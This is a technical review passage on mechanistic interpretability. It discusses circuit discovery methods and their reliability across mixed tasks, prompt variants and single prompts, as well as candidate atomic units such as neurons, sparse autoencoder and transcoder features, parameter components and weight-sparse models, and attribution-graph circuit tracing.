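Localization methods average their scores over a dataset and return one subgraph, which makes sense only if the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt. But a person named the task and chose the dataset, and the model may use different mechanisms for different prompts. The usual procedure doesn't check for this, and it would return one subgraph even if the model used two mechanisms. Conversely, researchers may find several different subgraphs for a single mechanism.

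### Mixing two tasks on purpose

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when a dataset contains two tasks. They used IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding (a prompt puts objects in labelled boxes and asks what one box contains). For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG separately on 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, and 600 split evenly between the two. They kept the top 5% of edges each time and measured each subgraph's faithfulness on both tasks. Some of the results are below.

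| Model | Tasks A and B | Subgraph from A: on A, on B | Subgraph from B: on A, on B | Subgraph from the mixture: on A, on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI, sequences | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding, IOI | 0.80, 0.18 | 0.47, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding, sequences | 0.80, 0.26 | −0.02, 0.62 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition, binding | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
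| Llama-3.1-8B | Binding, sequences | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |

In GPT-2, the subgraph for sequences gives a lower logit difference on IOI than corrupting every edge does. Yet the subgraph from the mixture does as well on each task as that task's own subgraph, so its faithfulness alone gives no reason to suspect that it covers two tasks.

The mixed subgraph appears to combine two mechanisms. For addition and binding in Llama, 28% of its edges are in both single-task subgraphs, 15% are only in the addition subgraph, 55% are only in the binding subgraph, and 2% are in neither. It therefore contains less than half of the addition subgraph but does as well on addition as that whole subgraph. This suggests that a limit of 5% of the edges, which is tens of thousands in a model of this size, leaves room for more than one mechanism. A tighter limit might have left room for only one.

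With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the pattern held for only seven of nine pairs. For addition and binding in Llama, EAP's mixed subgraph scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on binding, so it mostly captured addition. Rai and colleagues claim only that a method can merge two mechanisms and that faithfulness may not reveal the merger.

### Variants of one task

Researchers don't normally mix tasks on purpose, so it matters more whether a single task can rely on several mechanisms without their noticing. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. For IOI, for example, they added a third person, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with labels like "Person X". They then compared 136 pairs of variants across the three models. They counted a subgraph as failing to transfer if it did worse on the other variant than that variant's own subgraph did, by more than the random choice of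 test prompts would explain.

Subgraphs transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither direction for seven. Transfer in one direction could mean that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, so Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs without transfer as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Four of these pairs are IOI variants and three are entity-binding variants. The position of the queried object matters in entity binding. In Qwen, the subgraph for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

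The test allows for noise in the test prompts but keeps each subgraph fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the subgraph would change if EAP-IG ran on a new sample of prompts.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for subgraphs:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
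3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run an ordinary method on each group.

On a GPT-2 dataset with three variants each of IOI and sequence completion, this gave seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer. In four of those pairs, subgraphs from different groups clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random groups produced a boundary in two of those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

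The clustering tended to make too many groups when the dataset contained variants of one task, so Rai and colleagues specified the number of variants. A researcher studying a new behaviour wouldn't know that number. The groups also depend on the attribution scores, so errors in the scores can create false differences between prompts or hide real ones.

### Different subgraphs, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth word. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band, and a control mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh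 samples per condition, which gave 75 subgraphs.

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two subgraphs as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, it averaged 0.385 for subgraphs from the same band and 0.366 for those from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, so someone comparing edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

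To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. The supposedly specialised edges therefore help almost equally with all words. In the four larger models, using the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with the common edges alone.

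Subgraphs also varied when only the sample of prompts changed. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet a subgraph from one run worked about as well on another run's test prompts. A likely reason is redundancy, as in the toy OR gate. Slight differences between prompts could change which of several interchangeable edges ACDC keeps.

To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these models, the average overlap was 0.789 within a rule and 0.211 between rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

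Transfer between word frequencies was still uneven in Pythia-1.4B, where subgraphs from rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on common words but subgraphs from common words had only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the subgraphs for rarer words being larger. Size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs in Rai and colleagues' study, where every subgraph was the same share of the model. But the size explanation does show that one-way transfer alone is weak evidence for a second mechanism.

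Both studies found that overlap is a poor guide to whether a subgraph transfers. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. The two studies' results may differ because they varied different things. Changing word frequency leaves the prompt's structure unchanged, while asking about a different position may require a different way of finding the answer.

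### Edges or whole outputs

Whether two subgraphs look interchangeable also depends on which edges the test leaves intact. An edge-level test keeps clean activations only on the subgraph's edges, while a source-level test keeps them on every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the subgraph.

Suppose node A feeds both B and C. One run of ACDC selects only the edge from A to B, and another selects only the edge from A to C. An edge-level test treats these as different subgraphs. A source-level test restores both edges each time, so it gives both subgraphs the same score even if only one works.

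The effect was very large in Pythia-1.4B, where the edges common to all conditions had an accuracy of about 0.12 in the edge-level test and 0.97 in the source-level test. From the source-level result alone, researchers might conclude that they had found nearly the whole mechanism, even though most of the performance depended on edges they hadn't selected. That result would also be weak evidence that two subgraphs are interchangeable, because the test makes them more alike.

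An edge-level test can still miss differences inside a node. ACDC makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so the test can also miss cases where two conditions use the same edge at different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to connections between whole components.

### The argument from non-identifiability

If several explanations pass every test, the tests can't tell researchers which one describes the model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability. Their argument is roughly as follows:

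1. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests. A circuit must reproduce the behaviour, for example, and a proposed algorithm must match the network's internal states under intervention.
2. These tests identify the explanation only if no rival passes them too.
3. In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate and test them all.
4. In small networks trained on Boolean functions, many candidates pass.
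5. Passing the tests therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is the only correct one.

The fourth step covers four kinds of ambiguity: several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, a circuit can have several interpretations, several algorithms can match the same network, and an algorithm can match different parts of the network's activation space.

The tests in the first step may be too weak. A completeness test, for example, rules out the one-head subgraphs of the toy OR gate, and Méloux and colleagues themselves point to a framework that requires several complementary tests. But better tests may not settle how to interpret a circuit. In electronics, the same physical gate computes AND if a high voltage means "true" and OR if a low voltage means "true". The task fixes the meaning of a network's inputs and outputs, but researchers have to work out the meaning of the units in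 between.

One objection to the second step is that we may not need a unique explanation. If two subgraphs work equally well on every relevant prompt, either one may be enough to predict the output, though removing only one may leave the behaviour in place, as with the OR gate.

Tiny networks may also not tell us much about language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the number of valid explanations in Méloux and colleagues' experiments grew dramatically with network size, and they see their own results as evidence that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, their experiments show only that ACDC can return many interchangeable subgraphs, not that several different algorithms fit the same language model. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they haven't established that the models contain several independent pathways.

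### A subgraph for a single prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a subgraph that explains the model's answer to one prompt, so they do not need to assume that a task has one mechanism. Attribution graphs also cover one prompt at a time, but they rely on auxiliary networks, while a query circuit consists of edges in the original model.

Ordinary faithfulness works badly for this, because on a single prompt the gap between the clean and corrupted runs may be tiny. Wu and Barez propose normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

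$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\{|1 - f|,\, 1\}$$

where $f$ is the faithfulness on that prompt. Like CMD, NDF penalises overshooting as much as falling short, but it always lies between 0 and 1. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while a subgraph scored 0.10. Its faithfulness was 2.15, so its NDF was 0.

NDF doesn't correct for a poorly chosen pair of prompts. On another question, the model did better on the corrupted prompt (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17), and a subgraph had an NDF of 0.68. It is hard to say what that subgraph explains, since corrupting the prompt didn't remove the model's preference for the right answer.

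EAP-IG is also noisier when run on a single prompt. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, its subgraphs for individual IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a subgraph scored over the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

The selected edges change considerably from prompt to prompt. Wu and Barez compared seven subgraphs of 500 edges each: one from scores averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts, one from a single prompt, and five from other IOI prompts used as paraphrases of that prompt. Only 66 edges (13% of each subgraph) appeared in all seven. This is still far more than chance, since even two random sets of 500 edges would share only about eight. In a broader comparison, 30 to 50% of the edges in a single-prompt subgraph also appeared in the dataset's subgraph.

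Wu and Barez use this variation to find better subgraphs. For a multiple-choice question, they have GPT-4o reword the question nine times and use EAP-IG to build a subgraph from each of the ten versions. They keep the subgraph with the highest NDF on the original question. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with nine subjects from MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions. Subgraphs with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, reached an average NDF of 0.6. Subgraphs built from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same average, and averaging the edge scores over all ten wordings did no better.

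Picking the best of ten subgraphs on the same question used for evaluation can improve the result by luck. But the best of ten random subgraphs stayed at an NDF of about 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so luck can't explain most of the improvement. Adding random noise to the original scores also produced some small, faithful subgraphs, though rewording worked better, so part of the benefit seems to come from trying several similar sets of edges.

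This result makes failed transfer tests harder to interpret. If a subgraph built from a prompt can fail on that same prompt while one built from a rewording succeeds, failure doesn't necessarily mean the model used a different mechanism. EAP-IG may have missed an edge. Averaging over 600 prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next. A query circuit for one astronomy question doesn't show how the model answers astronomy questions in general, or even whether it would use the same edges if the wording changed slightly. To make a general claim, a researcher would have to find circuits for many prompts and decide which ones show the same mechanism, which brings back the problem of grouping.

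Even for one prompt, the explanation covers only what the corruption changes. Wu and Barez replace the exam question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged. Their subgraphs therefore show how the question affects the model's choice, but can miss a preference that doesn't depend on the question, such as a bias towards option A.

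## What can count as an atomic component

Even the right list of heads and MLP layers leaves open what happens inside each one. The Qwen3-4B study located the nodes that matter for temporal preference but did not divide them further. To continue, a researcher has to choose smaller units and decide when to stop dividing. The aim is to reach "atomic" components, but the word can mean several things:

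- The architecture offers nothing smaller. A neuron outputs one number, for example, so it has no inner parts to patch.
- The unit has a single meaning, which means it responds to one concept or does one job on every input.
- Dividing the unit further would not improve predictions of the behaviour. On IOI, it may be enough to know that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to.

A neuron can be atomic in the sense that it is indivisible, but not in the sense that it has a single meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Its output can't be split, but a researcher can't tell from the output alone which of the three was in the prompt. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

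### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a direction in activation space and let the directions overlap. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence supports this account.

Suppose three concepts share two neurons. Their directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. A later layer detects a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction.

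| Concepts present | Two activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only one concept is present, a ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves the right answer. When two are present, each concept's reading is halved, so the scheme works well only if concepts rarely occur together. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it is the directions that each have a single meaning, not the neurons.

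However, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. With the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), two neurons represent two concepts without interference, but each neuron responds to both. The post also describes cases in which a model represents concepts nonlinearly or has no separate features at all, so looking for one direction per concept could fail.

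### Neurons

In its simplest form, an MLP layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$, where $g$ applies the same nonlinear function to each entry of its input separately. The neurons are the numbers that come out of $g$, so researchers don't have to train anything extra to get them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too easily. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons. Neurons have a special role because $g$ acts on each one separately, whereas the output coordinates are arbitrary, since one could rotate the output vector and adjust the rest of the model without changing what the model computes.

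On subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With RelP scoring, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them nearly eliminated the behaviour. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. This circuit contains only MLP neurons, so it doesn't describe the attention that carries information from the subject to the verb.

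Arora, Wu and colleagues also studied how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

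These results show that few neurons matter for a task, but they don't show that each neuron has only one meaning. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The role of these two neurons in this question is clear only from the other neurons that are active. Arora, Wu and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

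### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the overlapping directions. Researchers train it on activations from one place in the model, such as the residual stream at a given layer. It computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $f$ is a longer list of feature activations, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

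$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where $S$ penalises active features. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero on any one token. Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature and describe what it has in common.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that such features could replace heads and neurons as the nodes of a circuit. Because people could understand the features, they could decide which ones to remove. In a method called SHIFT, removing features that a person judged irrelevant to a classifier's task made the classifier generalise better. Marks and colleagues also built thousands of circuits for behaviours found by an automatic procedure.

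The main drawback is the part of $x$ that the features fail to reconstruct. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The altered model did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A circuit made only of features can therefore leave out much of what the model uses.

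### Transcoder features

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the model, not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it receives an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Each feature has an input direction, which determines when it activates, and an output direction, which determines what it adds. It therefore describes a small step of computation, and researchers can link these steps into a graph. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and several later ones.

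But a transcoder may produce the right output in a different way from the MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder is wider than the original layer and often has different nonlinear units, so it can perform computations that the layer could not. In the extreme case, it could memorise the training data with one feature per example, giving accurate outputs on those examples with features that don't correspond to any mechanism in the model. Transcoders also cover only the MLP layers, so attention requires other methods.

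### Parameter components

Another approach is to divide the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that researchers should look for mechanisms there, because training changes the weights. Each component in its proposed method takes as much memory as the whole network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller by writing each weight matrix as a sum:

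$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each term is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_c$ and writes that amount of $u_c$. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training repeats these steps:

1. For each input, auxiliary networks predict a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent.
2. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. One with $g_c = 1$ stays intact, while one with $g_c = 0$ may end up at any strength.
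3. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its output with the original.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictions to keep the outputs close and the sum close to $W$, while penalising high importance values.

Because the strengths are random, the test covers many combinations of removals. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both have to count as important. Redundancy is still ambiguous. In the toy OR gate, either head could pass the test as the only important one.

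Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a stricter version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This version also searches for the subcomponent strengths that disrupt the output most, again altering only the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each token position.

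Many of these subcomponents had clear roles that spanned several attention heads. In the second layer, none of the query or key subcomponents was confined to one head. One query-key pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating its query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while most other query subcomponents had little effect on it. One head in the layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but other heads also contribute to the mechanism. The same heads also take part in other computations, such as detecting phrases like "it is".

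The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached with 8 to 12% of its training compute. Supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also matter. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of them, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they expect that much more is achievable. They also saw signs that some subcomponents, though very simple pieces of a matrix, take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their activation.

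### Models with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models with units that are easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

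Each node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual coordinate. Each edge is one nonzero weight. On 20 small Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron activates on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's activation to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string.

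In another task, the model must decide how many brackets to close. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the units are fine enough for researchers to predict the model's behaviour from them.

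*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses single weights as its components. It reports individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not in ordinary ones.

Sparse weights don't guarantee that each node has a single meaning, however. Some nodes in the string circuit respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A new sparse model doesn't directly explain an existing model such as Qwen3-4B. Gao and colleagues have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

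### Why no dictionary is privileged

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that changing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, meaning its number of features, changes the units it finds but never makes them unique, complete and atomic all at once. They say that a model's true features would have to meet all three conditions, where atomic means that the features don't divide into smaller ones. Researchers once hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set.

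One reason is feature splitting. A feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. A larger dictionary can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two active features to represent a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary even though it contains no new information.

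Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. The smaller dictionary had been missing information, since adding such features to it tended to improve its reconstruction.

A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, broke an "Einstein" feature into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the pieces explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so many features may contain something that this division misses.

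Absorption is a related problem. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "snake". Every "snake" starts with S, so the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "snake" feature. The general feature then doesn't activate on "snake". Someone who expects it to, based on its description, might wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing the first letter.

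The units an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two researchers could therefore get different units from the same model and text.

Parameter decomposition seems less prone to splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. The researchers attribute the difference to the random strengths, which can switch on extra specialised copies when they aren't needed and so make the output too large. A stable count doesn't show that each run found the same subcomponents, though.

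### Units that only have to be useful

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, a unit only has to help researchers predict the model's behavior or change it in a planned way.

The best choice then depends on what researchers want to predict or change. To suppress blue in every shape, they can remove one feature from the six-feature dictionary, but they must remove three from the nine-feature dictionary. The nine-feature dictionary is more convenient for suppressing only blue squares. For the Qwen3-4B nodes, the test would be whether smaller units predict or change the model's choices better than whole heads and MLP layers do.

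This reply answers the objection if the aim is prediction or control, but it limits what researchers can claim about the model. A useful "Einstein" feature isn't evidence that the model has one component for Einstein, since another dictionary may use several features for him. Researchers also have to compare the feature's usefulness with that of simpler methods.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this by editing one subcomponent by hand so that their model would complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but a conventional small add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. When trained on ten examples, the add-on had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens but more across the whole dataset. They deliberately chose an easy case, in which few subcomponents seemed to be involved and those dealt only with emoticons.

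## Tracing a circuit through features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and draw a graph of how those features produce the answer to one prompt. The graph shows how one feature leads to the next, which a list of features doesn't. The team developed the method at Anthropic, using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

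They chose transcoders because signals are hard to follow through an MLP layer. The neurons respond nonlinearly, so an earlier feature's effect on the layer's output depends on the layer's other inputs. A transcoder feature replaces this step with a single unit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already used this idea on GPT-2 small. If researchers also hold attention fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations.

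### Replacing the MLP layers

Instead of an ordinary transcoder for each MLP layer, Ameisen and colleagues train one cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to later layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of its MLP. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

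Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains everything that feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ writes. The penalty on active features uses the tanh function, which levels off, so a very strong activation costs little more than a moderate one.

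The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. For open models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

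Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features can write to several layers. When the 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the model because it can't show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, as they did in the longer graph.

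The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLP outputs. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so errors can build up.

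### An exact copy for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three more changes:

1. They record the attention weights from the original model and use them as fixed numbers.
2. They do the same for the denominators in the normalisation steps.
3. At every layer and token, they add a fixed vector equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

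The result is the local replacement model. On this prompt, its activations and logits exactly match those of the original.

The third step guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. If the transcoder predicted zero everywhere, the fixed vectors would contain the entire MLP outputs and the logits would still match. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate at one point but can become inaccurate away from it. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why each head reads from the positions it does.

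### Edges that add up

The attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, prompt tokens, errors and the most likely next tokens. An error node holds one of the fixed vectors from the third step. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains it.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

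where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up every linear path between them. A path can stay in the residual stream or go through the OV parts of attention heads, whose fixed attention weights then scale it.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and we want its edge to a "Texas" feature at a later token. One head at the later token gives the Dallas feature's token an attention weight of 0.6. After passing through the head's OV part, the Dallas feature's output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the Texas feature's input direction. If there are no other paths, the weight between the features is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the edge is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

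The edges into a feature, plus its bias terms, add up to its pre-activation, which is its value before the threshold:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The rest of this invented example might look like this:

| Input to the "Texas" feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "State" feature | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Foreign country" feature | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
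| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Bias | | | −0.1 |
| **Pre-activation** | | | **1.2** |

If the threshold is 0.5, the Texas feature has an activation of 1.2. Without the Dallas feature, the sum would be 0.6, which is still above the threshold. Without the state feature as well, the sum would be 0 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

Researchers can trace each source back to its own sources until only tokens and errors are left. Ge and colleagues proved that in their version of the graph, the contributions of these starting nodes add up to the activation of the target. Researchers can therefore calculate how much of an activation a smaller graph accounts for without removing anything from the model, so backup heads can't interfere. But the calculation describes the frozen graph, and the original model may behave differently.

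### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it in four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target. In the example above, the four edges have shares of 0.35, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.18.
2. Multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output, and add up the results for all paths. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, the sum over paths of every length is $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
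3. Keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence on the output.
4. Among their edges, keep those that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

Pruning typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the first step ignores signs, a feature whose positive and negative paths cancel out can remain even if removing it would barely change the output.

The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues group the three features into a supernode and treat it as one unit.

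The researchers grouped the features by hand because no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed. They used groups partly to deal with feature splitting. When they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, so there was no single feature for saying that word.

### From Dallas to Austin

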